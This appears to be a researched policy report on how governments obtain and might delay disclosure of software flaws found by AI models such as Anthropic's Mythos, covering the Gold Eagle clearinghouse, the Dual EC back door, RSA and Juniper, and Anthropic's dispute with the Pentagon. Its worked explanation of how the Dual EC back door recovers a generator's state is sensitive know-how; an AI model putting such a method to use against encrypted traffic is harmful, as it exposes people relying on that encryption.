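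The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 contains a more useful limit. Agencies may use information that companies share under the Act only for listed purposes, which include protecting computer systems, responding to specific threats of death or serious economic harm, and prosecuting certain crimes. The list doesn't include general foreign intelligence, but an agency could argue that breaking into a terrorist's phone responds to a specific threat, or that spying on foreign hackers protects American systems. The limit applies only if the submission qualifies under the Act, and K&L Gates warns companies not to assume that a report sent through a university-run platform qualifies.

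Carnegie Mellon's role raises a further question about who can read VINCE reports. CERT/CC belongs to the university's Software Engineering Institute, which the Pentagon sponsors. K&L Gates explains that such institutes must be independent and free of conflicts of interest, so that companies can trust them with sensitive information, but must also fully disclose their affairs to their sponsor. That doesn't show that Pentagon hackers can read the reports, but the government could reassure developers by publishing a rule against it.

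The 2015 Act also protects companies that meet its conditions when they submit flaws. It shields them from lawsuits over the sharing, and the public can't obtain their reports through freedom-of-information requests. An official said in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law. Congress has let the Act lapse several times, and as of early September its latest extension was due to expire on 30 September 2026.

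Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, argued in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that unclear protections could make companies reluctant to report flaws, especially unpatched ones. He was mainly concerned about legal and regulatory trouble for the company. The risk of espionage is another reason for developers to hesitate. They can reduce that risk by telling the vendor about a flaw no later than they tell the government.

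### The case against Gold Eagle

Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was already coordinating the repair of flaws well. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security company Chainguard had started projects to do this. Stamos also pointed out that Congress had given CISA this responsibility and that the Trump administration had then weakened the agency. He wanted the government to rebuild it.

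Other critics thought a clearinghouse could help but doubted that this one had the staff or reach. Moussouris argued that Gold Eagle could prevent duplicate searches only among its participants, since researchers elsewhere would keep scanning whatever they chose. She also said CERT/CC lacked the funding for enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, expected most finders to keep reporting flaws to vendors and maintainers first.

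A central collection of unpatched flaws would also attract thieves. Moussouris asked why a hacker would attack more than a thousand separate projects and companies instead of "the bug jackpot all in one place". Anthropic already has a large collection, so Gold Eagle would give thieves a second target. Gold Eagle was already taking in flaws when an official told The Record at the launch that administrators were still building a way to distribute them without leaks.

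The government replies that Gold Eagle supplements private efforts and existing disclosure programmes, and that CISA helps to run it. Officials also say that engineers from government and industry will help fix flaws as well as sort them. The promised help with fixes matters most for open-source projects, whose maintainers already have far more reports from Anthropic than they have been able to patch. Getting checked reports faster would not help them much unless they also had more time to repair the code. Lorenc thought the government would do better to tell organisations which flaws affected them and what they could do about them. Officials, unlike most volunteer maintainers, know which industries foreign hackers are targeting.

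### Testing the models before release

Under the executive order, a developer can also voluntarily give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers and officials then choose the early partners together. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to require a licence for new models. The arrangement was due by early August.

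The order calls for "appropriate" limits on confidentiality and use but does not define them. This matters because the agency could run its own searches if the developer's terms allowed it. At the price of Anthropic's OpenBSD search, 100 similar searches would cost about $2 million. The flaws found would be new and unknown to the vendors, so the Vulnerabilities Equities Process would normally apply, and officials could decide to keep some secret. A developer could thus help a government stockpile flaws without ever seeing them.

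Some companies have agreed to tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. Gold reports in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* that the three companies agreed in May 2026 to let the center examine their models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements with its predecessor in 2024. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations. These tests are meant to measure how dangerous a model is, and the companies have not publicly committed to handing over every flaw a model finds in other people's software.

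Intelligence agencies have tested Mythos on their own classified systems. At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, attributing this to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. An unnamed official later confirmed to AP that Mythos had identified weaknesses within hours, but said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

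The difference matters because a weakness may be hard to reach, or may need to be combined with several others before it gives an intruder control. Warner was repeating what he had heard from Rudd, the official would not be named, and the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Neither account includes how many systems the agencies tested or how much access the model had at the start. Together they support the claim that Mythos quickly found real weaknesses in sensitive systems, but not the claim that an outsider with Mythos could have broken into nearly all of them.

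According to the official, the agencies ran the tests through Project Glasswing, so a programme for private defenders also gave the government access. CPO Magazine cites reports that both the NSA and CISA have used Mythos to search government code and networks for weaknesses, even though Anthropic was on a federal blacklist at the time. CISA's use is less well documented than the NSA's. Either agency would be looking for flaws in the government's own systems, which the government has good reason to fix. But banks and hospitals run much of the same software, so these searches can also turn up flaws in their systems.

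### Allied governments and requests for delay

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so allied officials have also had access to leading models. Its published results describe what the models can do and do not show that it received Anthropic's list of unpatched flaws. The White House describes Gold Eagle's partners as American infrastructure companies and open-source groups, and the launch statement sets no terms for sharing findings with other governments.

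Allies can still learn about particular flaws in other ways. The 2017 charter lets American officials share a flaw with allied governments at a classified level, even while withholding it from the vendor. Glasswing's looser terms also allow a bank in the programme to warn its central bank about a flaw in payment software.

On 15 July, CISA and the NSA joined British, Dutch and Japanese cybersecurity bodies in publishing advice on how companies should handle reports of flaws from outside researchers. Inside Privacy reports that the agencies encouraged open procedures for receiving reports and for assessing and fixing the flaws. The advice did not give any of the governments access to an AI developer's findings.

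As far as is known, the American government has asked developers to hold back only models. The White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model, and the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's. Public accounts of Gold Eagle, the pre-release agreements and the Mythos tests do not mention any government asking a developer to delay telling a vendor about a flaw or to keep one from the public. This is only weak evidence that none has asked, because officials would probably make such a request in secret and Anthropic's policy would not require the company to reveal it.

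## How have governments secretly got security firms to weaken or withhold protection?

A government that wants to spy through a commercial product can get the company to weaken it, or to keep quiet for a while about a flaw that is already there. Officials would probably make either request in secret, so the few older cases that became public are the best guide to how they might approach an AI developer. The best-documented case concerns Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), a formula for producing random numbers. The NSA supplied it, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, approved it in 2006. Strong evidence that the NSA had built in a weakness emerged only in 2013.

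### How Dual EC works

Encryption depends on random numbers. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers use secret random numbers to agree on a key that scrambles their messages. An eavesdropper who can predict those numbers can work out the key. Computers collect only a little true randomness, so they use a formula called a generator to stretch it into a long series of numbers. The generator keeps a secret number, its internal state, and updates it at every step. Some of its outputs become secret keys, while others cross the internet unencrypted, so nobody should be able to work out the state from an output.

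Dual EC does this with an elliptic curve, a set of points that mathematicians can add together to get other points. Adding a point P to itself *s* times gives a point called *s*P. This is quick to compute, but nobody is known to have a practical way of working backwards from P and *s*P to find *s*. The standard specifies two public points, P and Q. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, set out what happens at each step if the current state is *s*:

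- The output is the x-coordinate of *s*Q, without its first 16 bits.
- The new state is the x-coordinate of *s*P.

The two points are always related by P = *d*Q, where *d* is a whole number. Someone given only P and Q can't find *d*, but whoever created the points could have chosen *d* first and used it to calculate one point from the other.

An attacker who knows *d* and sees one full output can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. The right one gives the point *s*Q. The attacker multiplies this point by *d* to get *s*P (*d* × *s*Q = *s* × *d*Q = *s*P), whose x-coordinate is the generator's new state. The attacker can then calculate later outputs, including the secret ones.

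A simplified version uses ordinary multiplication instead of the curve and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 101. Let Q = 7 and *d* = 5, so P = 35, and let the secret state be 20.

| Step | Secret state | Output (state × 7) | New state (state × 35) | Attacker's sum (output × 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 140, remainder 39 | 700, remainder 94 | 195, remainder 94 |
| 2 | 94 | 658, remainder 52 | 3,290, remainder 58 | 260, remainder 58 |
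| 3 | 58 | 406, remainder 2 | 2,030, remainder 10 | 10 |

The attacker sees only the first output, 39, and multiplies it by 5 to get the new state, 94. The attacker can then predict the next two outputs, 52 and 2, before the generator produces them. In this toy example, anyone can see that 35 is 5 × 7, but on the real curve, only someone who had created the points from *d*, or who could break this whole kind of encryption, would know the multiplier.

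### How it became a standard

Dual EC appeared in a draft American standard in June 2004. That October John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for some random private key. Anyone who held that private key could get *d*. Deriving Q from a public recipe would have been safer, because nobody could then have known the private key. Johnson wrote that the NSA had "kyboshed" this idea and that he was "not allowed to publicly discuss it".

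By January 2005 two cryptographers connected with Certicom, a Canadian company, had worked out the attack, and Certicom applied for a patent on ways to use it and ways to prevent it. The US patent office sent the application to the Defense Department, which could have asked for a secrecy order but recommended against one. The application became public in July 2006, a month after NIST approved the standard, and went almost unnoticed until December 2013.

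Niels Ferguson, a Microsoft researcher, also raised the problem with the American standards committee in 2005. According to Kelsey, the NSA answered that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted its existing devices to be eligible for government certification. NIST then added instructions for users to generate their own points, but advised against it. The certification rules accepted only the NSA's points, so a company that wanted a certificate for Dual EC had to use them.

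Dual EC entered the international standard in a similar way. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved a draft without it. The American delegation objected to the entire document and supplied a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC. The International Organization for Standardization published a standard with Dual EC in 2005.

In August 2007 Shumow and Ferguson described the attack in a short conference talk, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. A back door is a hidden way into a product, known to whoever put it there. Shumow and Ferguson pointed out that the standard did not explain how Q had been derived. Bruce Schneier publicized the warning more widely that November, but NIST wrote to him that it had no evidence anyone had the secret numbers and would not withdraw the generator. Dual EC was thousands of times slower than its rivals and its outputs were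 slightly biased, so most cryptographers assumed nobody would use it.

On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times* and others published reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness in Dual EC, and the agency had privately called its campaign for the international standard "a challenge in finesse". That month NIST advised against using Dual EC, and it withdrew the algorithm in 2014.

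Richard George, a former technical director of the NSA's defensive arm, gave an innocent explanation in 2014. He said the agency had wanted the generator for its own use, expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and was happy for others to pick their own points. His account is hard to reconcile with the certification rules or with the order to Johnson to keep quiet. Nobody outside the NSA has ever seen *d*, so there is no strict proof that the agency kept it, but the other evidence is strong.

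A March 2007 change to the standard is more ambiguous. The 2006 version let users mix in extra data, which often happened to block the attack. The revision added a step that made the attack work again. The step's official purpose was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the generator's internal state. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* (2014) suggests that the NSA noticed the extra data was blocking the attack and persuaded NIST to add the step. This fits the facts, but the researchers call it a theory.

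### The RSA contract

RSA Security, one of the best-known companies in the field, made Dual EC the default generator in its BSAFE toolkit in 2004, and other companies built BSAFE into their own products. *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (Menn, 2013) reported, based on two sources familiar with the contract, that RSA had received $10 million in a deal that made the NSA's formula the default. The sum was more than a third of the relevant division's revenue for the previous year.

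In a statement that Princeton CITP reproduced, RSA "categorically" denied making a secret contract to use a "known flawed" generator. It also denied ever making a contract "with the intention of weakening" its products. RSA did not deny the payment in either sentence, and both could be true if it took the money believing the generator was sound. Several of the dozen current and former employees Menn interviewed said officials had misled the company, though most of the dozen thought RSA had been wrong to agree.

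RSA can more plausibly claim ignorance for what it did in 2004 than for what it did after Shumow and Ferguson's talk. It kept Dual EC as the default for six more years, although NIST's refusal to withdraw the algorithm made this easier to defend.

RSA's trust in the NSA was also understandable. ASIS International's *RSA executive chairman addresses NSA allegations at cyber conference* (2014) quotes Art Coviello's reply that the company's work with the NSA had been public for nearly a decade. It also describes the Information Assurance Directorate, the defensive arm of the agency where George worked, which protects national security systems. A company can end up helping an agency's spying even if it deals only with the agency's defensive staff.

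Bernstein and colleagues describe 2014 tests of how useful the back door could be. Since the researchers did not know the real *d*, they replaced the standard points with their own. A small research cluster then recovered the state from a web connection in less than three seconds for one version of BSAFE and in about an hour for another. In 2008, an NSA employee had co-written a proposal, with Defense Department funding, for web connections to reveal more random data. BSAFE included this as an option, and it would have cut the work of the slower attack by a factor of about 65,000.

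### Juniper and the replaced point

Juniper Networks makes firewalls that also run virtual private networks (VPNs), which are encrypted connections across the internet. In October 2008 it released a version of ScreenOS, the firewalls' operating system, that used Dual EC. Juniper had replaced the standard Q with one of its own.

In 2012 unknown intruders replaced the Q in Juniper's source code, and Juniper shipped the altered software to customers for more than three years. Another unauthorised change, which reached customers by April 2013, added a hidden password that gave full control of a firewall. On 17 December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found "unauthorized code" during an internal review. Fortune (2015) cited a CNN report that the FBI was investigating.

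Juniper's announcement left out most of the technical explanation. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues worked it out by reverse-engineering dozens of versions of the software in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (2016). In a shorter account, *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018), they conclude that the most important changes were those Juniper's own engineers had apparently made in the 2008 release.

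Juniper had said in 2013 that its firewalls were safe because they passed Dual EC's output through a second generator, which would have hidden it from attackers. But a programming mistake prevented this. Two parts of the program shared a counter, which had already reached its stopping value by the time the second generator was due to start, so the firewall sent out raw Dual EC output. In the 2008 release, a random number that each VPN connection reveals also grew from 20 bytes to 32. The attack needs about 26 bytes, so the old length would have prevented it.

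To test this, the researchers bought a Juniper firewall and installed a Q for which they knew *d*. They set up three kinds of VPN connection and decrypted each one using only its recorded traffic. Ordinary testing could not have revealed the intruders' change, because output made with the new Q looks as random as output made with the old one. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS had also missed that the second generator never ran.

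Juniper's first repair restored its old Q. It did not promise to remove Dual EC until the press had covered the researchers' findings. It has not explained how it created that Q or why it chose Dual EC, despite a congressional hearing and questions to its security chief.

Bloomberg offered a partial answer in a September 2021 investigation, which Kingsbury (2021) reposted as *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers*. Citing an internal document and unnamed sources, it reported that the Pentagon had tied some contracts to the use of Dual EC, that some Juniper engineers had been worried about it, and that a Chinese hacking group known as APT 5 had made the 2012 change. Even if all of this is right, a request to use Dual EC does not prove that the Pentagon asked for the programming mistake or the longer random number. The NSA would also have needed to know the *d*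 for Juniper's Q to use the weakness, and nobody has shown that it did.

### Microsoft's early warnings

Unlike Juniper and RSA, which sold weakened products, Microsoft gave officials information about flaws it was already fixing. *The US Uses Vulnerability Data for Offensive Purposes* (Schneier, 2013) quotes a June 2013 Bloomberg report that Microsoft told US intelligence agencies about bugs in its software before it released the fixes. Two unnamed US officials said this let the government exploit flaws in software sold to foreign governments. Microsoft did not ask, and could not be told, how officials used the information.

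According to The Next Web, Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, said the warnings gave the government "an early start" on protecting its systems. Microsoft had announced a programme of this kind three years earlier, which Nextgov's *Microsoft to give governments heads up on security vulnerabilities* (2010) describes as a way for governments to protect critical infrastructure. Members had to belong to two existing Microsoft programmes for sharing security information with governments. The early sharing was therefore already public in 2013, but the claim that spies used it was new.

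Both descriptions can be correct, because an agency that learns how to protect a Windows computer also learns how to attack an unprotected one. Schneier asked whether Microsoft would delay a patch if officials requested it, but the report contained no evidence either way. A delay would have been a much larger favour, because it would have left every customer exposed for longer.

Bloomberg found similar cooperation by thousands of companies, which gave information to US agencies, often willingly, and received benefits such as access to classified intelligence, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Government Spying Extends Far Beyond PRISM* (2013). Apparently few people inside the companies knew, according to Help Net Security's *U.S. tech companies sharing bug info with U.S. govt before releasing fixes*.

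AI developers have also begun to give officials early notice. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described new attacks on two cryptographic designs, including HAWK, a digital signature method meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers in June, according to CyberScoop. It also coordinated with NIST, the US government and industry partners before publishing, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*. Anthropic was open about this. No system in use was at risk, so an intelligence agency had little reason to want publication delayed. An agency would have a strong reason to want a delay if a model found a practical attack on encryption that foreign governments rely on.

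### How the secrets came out

| Secret | When it began | When it came out | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual EC could contain a back door | 2004 | 2007 | Researchers studied the published formula |
| The NSA apparently built the weakness on purpose | By 2004 | 2013 | Snowden leaked documents |
| The NSA blocked a safer way to make Q | 2004 | 2014 | Johnson's email became public |
| RSA received $10 million | About 2004 | 2013 | Two people told a reporter |
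| ScreenOS exposed raw Dual EC output | 2008 | After December 2015 | Outsiders took the software apart |
| Intruders replaced Juniper's Q | 2012 | 2015 | Juniper reviewed its own code |
| The Pentagon allegedly tied contracts to Dual EC | Around 2008 | 2021 | Unnamed sources spoke to Bloomberg |

Researchers could find the technical weaknesses because anyone could read the formula or buy a firewall, but it still took them years, partly because few people were looking. The requests behind the weaknesses were better hidden, and evidence of them came from leaked or released documents and from people willing to talk. The table includes only cases that became public, so the typical delay may be longer than the delays shown there.

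### Would the same methods work on a delayed report?

Suppose the NSA learns that an AI developer has found a serious flaw in a router that a foreign ministry uses, and asks the developer to wait six months before telling the manufacturer. The developer could comply just by leaving the report in its queue, without altering a product or paying for anything. Anthropic's queue already contains thousands of reports.

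Standards and certification would do little to help the NSA get AI developers to delay reporting flaws. They worked for Dual EC because many companies had to choose a random number generator and wanted approval for their products. A developer doesn't need anyone's approval to send a report late. Officials could press for disclosure standards with long waiting periods, but Anthropic and OpenAI already have no fixed time limit for reporting a flaw.

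A government could use money or the hope of future government business to get a frontier developer to keep quiet about software flaws. But RSA's $10 million contract was large for the division that received it, and the same sum might not tempt a frontier developer. A payment for silence would also create records and witnesses, and two people who knew about RSA's contract eventually talked to a reporter.

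Officials who wanted a developer to delay disclosing a flaw would probably do best to appeal privately to a few executives. They could say that agents were using the flaw to follow a terrorist. The executives could not check this, and if the briefing was classified, they could not repeat it to their engineers. They might believe that agreeing was right, and sometimes it would be. But some RSA employees believed that officials had concealed what they knew about Dual EC, and officials seeking a delay would have the same reason to leave things out.

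An AI developer could easily keep such an arrangement secret, with or without a formal gag order. Johnson's email mentions only that the NSA did not allow him to discuss the safer method in public. With thousands of findings in the queue, the developer's engineers might not notice that one had stalled, and a manager could tell anyone who asked that the software's maintainers were busy.

This kind of delay would pose a different danger to the public than Dual EC did. The NSA calls a weakness that only it can use NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". Dual EC came close, because an attacker needed the secret number *d*, though the Juniper intruders showed that someone else could substitute a constant whose matching secret they knew. An ordinary router flaw has no such protection, so anyone who finds it can use it, and other people with capable models may already be searching the same code. But the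 delay ends when the developer reports the flaw, while Dual EC stayed in products for years.

Outsiders would find a delay in reporting a flaw harder to detect than a back door, because there would be no suspicious formula or altered software to examine. If somebody else reported the flaw first, the developer's records might show that it had known for months, but that alone would not explain why it had waited. The reason might emerge if an employee spoke up or an auditor compared the records with the company's messages to officials.

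If an AI developer regularly took longer to report flaws in routers and phones than equally serious flaws in, say, video software, an outsider with enough dates could notice the pattern. Anthropic would have to publish when it found and reported each flaw to allow that comparison, which would still miss any flaw it never reported.

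## Do national-security contracts divide a developer's loyalties?

Since 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have signed agreements to supply AI to the Pentagon, and by April 2026 the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A developer with such customers has a conflict of interest when it finds a flaw in other people's software. Under its disclosure policy, it should tell the vendor, which makes everyone who runs the software safer. But an agency using the same flaw to spy on a foreign ministry benefits when the report is delayed. The agency is also a paying customer, unlike most of the people at risk, who don't know the flaw exists.

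Some government customers want flaws repaired promptly, including CISA and military offices that run the affected software. The NSA is the hard case because it both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones.

### How a contract could delay a report

A developer may find a flaw while working for an agency, which can then classify the finding and stop the developer from warning the vendor.

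Employees with security clearances can also learn things they may not tell their colleagues. In *U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude*, Poulson quotes a June 2026 *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the NSA to guide the agency's use of the technology and "customise models for specific applications". The agency was beginning to use Mythos for cyberattacks (Ferreira, 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*).

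Suppose one of those engineers learns that the NSA is using a flaw in a popular router. An ordinary scan at Anthropic then finds the same flaw, and a colleague asks the engineer whether to report it this week or next month. The engineer can't explain what is at stake and may feel obliged to favour delay, and even an honest answer could reveal the NSA's secret.

The developer of a custom model may never see what an agency finds with it. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude or directly observe how the department used it. Engineers working inside the agency might see more.

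Fear of losing business can lead a developer to delay reporting a flaw even if no one asks it to. A manager who knows that the NSA, a customer, values access to certain routers might leave a report about them in the queue to avoid annoying the agency.

### The known contracts and their terms

The four companies' main Pentagon agreements date from the summer of 2025 and had the same maximum value.

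| Developer | Known agreements since 2025 | Value | Public information about limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pentagon, July 2025, later cancelled | Up to $200 million over two years | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare |
| Anthropic | NSA, close to completion in May 2026 | Not public | Reported bar on processing Americans' data |
| Google | Pentagon, July 2025 | Up to $200 million | Contract not public |
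| OpenAI | Pentagon, June 2025 | Up to $200 million | Contract not public |
| OpenAI | Pentagon, classified use, 2026 | Not public | OpenAI says it rules out domestic mass surveillance and limits use in autonomous weapons |
| xAI | Pentagon, July 2025 | Up to $200 million | Contract not public |

The Pentagon had also been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national-security users, through other companies' platforms since March 2025. Poulson notes that the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the NSA, has disclosed two small contracts with Anthropic for training and software licences.

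In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services. Gamereactor's *Pentagon officially labels Anthropic a supply chain risk "effective immediately"* reports OpenAI's deal for classified use but does not give the deal's value or terms.

The terms made public so far don't address flaws that a model finds in other people's software. The closest is the usage policy Anthropic wrote for the Pentagon, which allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Under that policy, an agency could apparently search for flaws to exploit. No public account mentions a duty to tell vendors about those flaws, or a right for the agency to make Anthropic wait before telling them, though the full contracts could contain either.

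### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law did not yet account for AI. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred.

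At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel its services. The court that later heard the case pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

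Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month transition for some, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal notice Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower, covering supplies for national-security systems. That morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, emailed him, "I think we are very close here". Manson and Eastland report in *Pentagon notifies Anthropic it’s deemed firm a supply-chain risk* that the military was still using Claude in operations against Iran, and that Claude had until recently been the only AI system able to run in the Pentagon's classified cloud.

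The Pentagon had relied on two supply-chain laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the label while it considered the case. The two courts then reached opposite results.

| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement provision dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
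| Ruling | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No, because the law concerns sabotage by adversaries | Yes, because Claude's restrictions could make it unreliable |
| Did the Pentagon punish it for its views? | Yes | No, the dispute was over a contract term |
| Was the process fair? | No | Yes |

Judge Rita Lin in California found the government's evidence "slim". The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could secretly access deployed models. The appeals court majority in Washington, however, saw "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that there was a risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law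 doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

Henderson's reading seems to fit the law better, because the law is about hidden threats in the supply chain and Anthropic had told the Pentagon exactly what it would not allow. But the majority's decision stands for now. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

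### The agencies that kept using Mythos

The government was using Anthropic's most capable hacking model while its lawyers defended the label. *NSA Taps Anthropic AI Amid War Dept Risk Warning* (Katz, 2026) relays an Axios report from April that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had access to Mythos Preview. The Next Web reported that in May the Pentagon's top technology official said the department was using Mythos to find and patch flaws across the government, even as it hurried to finish replacing Anthropic.

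A shortage of chips may explain part of the contradiction. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*, citing the *New York Times*, reported in May that intelligence agencies didn't have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, but that Mythos could run on older ones. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had personally approved an NSA contract that left out the "any lawful use" clause and barred the model from processing Americans' data. The White House wanted to use the contract as a template for other companies. It isn't publicly known whether the parties signed it in that form.

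In June, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5. The headlines on two versions of one article point to different causes. Nextgov published it as DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026), and Defense One published it as *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The second explanation fits the timing better, since Anthropic had turned off Mythos 5 for all customers on 12 June to comply with the Commerce Department's export order. If that explanation is right, one part of the government accidentally cut off another. Some American partners in Project Glasswing kept the older preview model, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

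The split continued into the autumn. In July three people told Reuters that CISA was using Mythos to scan government code, and two of them said it had already found many flaws (NDTV, *US Cybersecurity Agency Uses Anthropic AI Model To Audit Government Software*). In September Michael said the Pentagon still considered Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*).

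### How much pressure each side could apply

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, and Poulson describes Anthropic as valued at $1.2 trillion by July, so losing the agreement would not have mattered much. But Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. If so, it lost at least ten times the agreement's maximum value. The government's power came mainly from its ability to frighten away other customers, and it would have some of that power even over a developer with no defence contracts.

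Anthropic also had bargaining power, because agencies wanted a model they could not easily replace. It lost its Pentagon contracts after refusing two demands, but within months the White House was reportedly ready to accept a contract without the disputed clause. Anthropic may lose this advantage if agencies get enough chips to run a competitor's model instead. The White House has approved $9 billion for new chips, but Congress must still agree.

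None of this shows how Anthropic would respond if an agency asked it to hold back a report about a flaw. The company fought the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, which Amodei had written about publicly. It had already agreed to let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive cyber operations, and there is no sign that they argued about disclosing flaws. A company could sincerely refuse to help surveil Americans and still agree to delay a report that would spoil an operation against a foreign army.

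The Washington ruling could make refusal riskier. In its petition, quoted in the Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says the majority's reading of the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". If a developer insisted on reporting every flaw within 90 days, including any that the Pentagon was using, officials could argue that this made the developer unreliable, and its good motives might not protect it. No court has considered such a case. The California ruling gives only limited reassurance, because Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers freely. The Pentagon could stop buying from a company whose disclosure policy it disliked.

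### Do the contracts do more good than harm?

The case against the contracts is strongest for the small number of flaws that an intelligence agency would want to exploit. Nobody at the NSA is likely to care when Anthropic reports a bug in a video library. But a flaw that opens the phones or routers of foreign officials is very useful to the agency until the vendor patches it, and it endangers everyone else who owns the same equipment. RSA's experience suggests that a security company can do serious harm while believing it is helping a respectable customer. A developer whose engineers adapt models for an agency's hackers also has more to lose by reporting a flaw they use than one that only sells standard subscriptions.

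Supporters can reply that government work gets flaws repaired. CISA's staff can scan government code that outside researchers aren't allowed to see, and officials can patch it without waiting for volunteers. If Anthropic refused all such work, those systems would be less secure, while the NSA would still have its own experts and other companies' models.

A contract also gives a developer a chance to set limits. The reported NSA terms on Americans' data would be a real gain if they took effect. But a developer can't easily enforce limits on work it cannot see. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon relied on the customer's promise, with no technical means of enforcement. Even asking questions was held against the company. In his memo justifying the label, Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during a military operation. He later traced this to a remark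 by one unnamed executive to another contractor, although Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

Thayer (2026) defends the military's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. That concern is reasonable for a model that might refuse an order in combat, but it is a weaker objection to a disclosure policy, because the Pentagon can know the policy in advance and someone else might report the same flaw at any time.

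On balance, contracts to find and fix flaws in the government's own systems are worth having. Adapting models for attack is much harder to combine with a promise to disclose flaws promptly, and a developer that does both should have to show how it keeps them separate.

### Separate teams, equal deadlines and published counts

A developer could leave decisions about which flaws to report, and when, to staff who have no access to classified or other agency work, have no sales targets, and record a reason for every delay. Federal procurement rules already address contractors' conflicts of interest, and agencies sometimes require a company to keep its teams apart. Those rules mainly protect the government as a buyer, so a developer would have to adopt this separation for the public's benefit.

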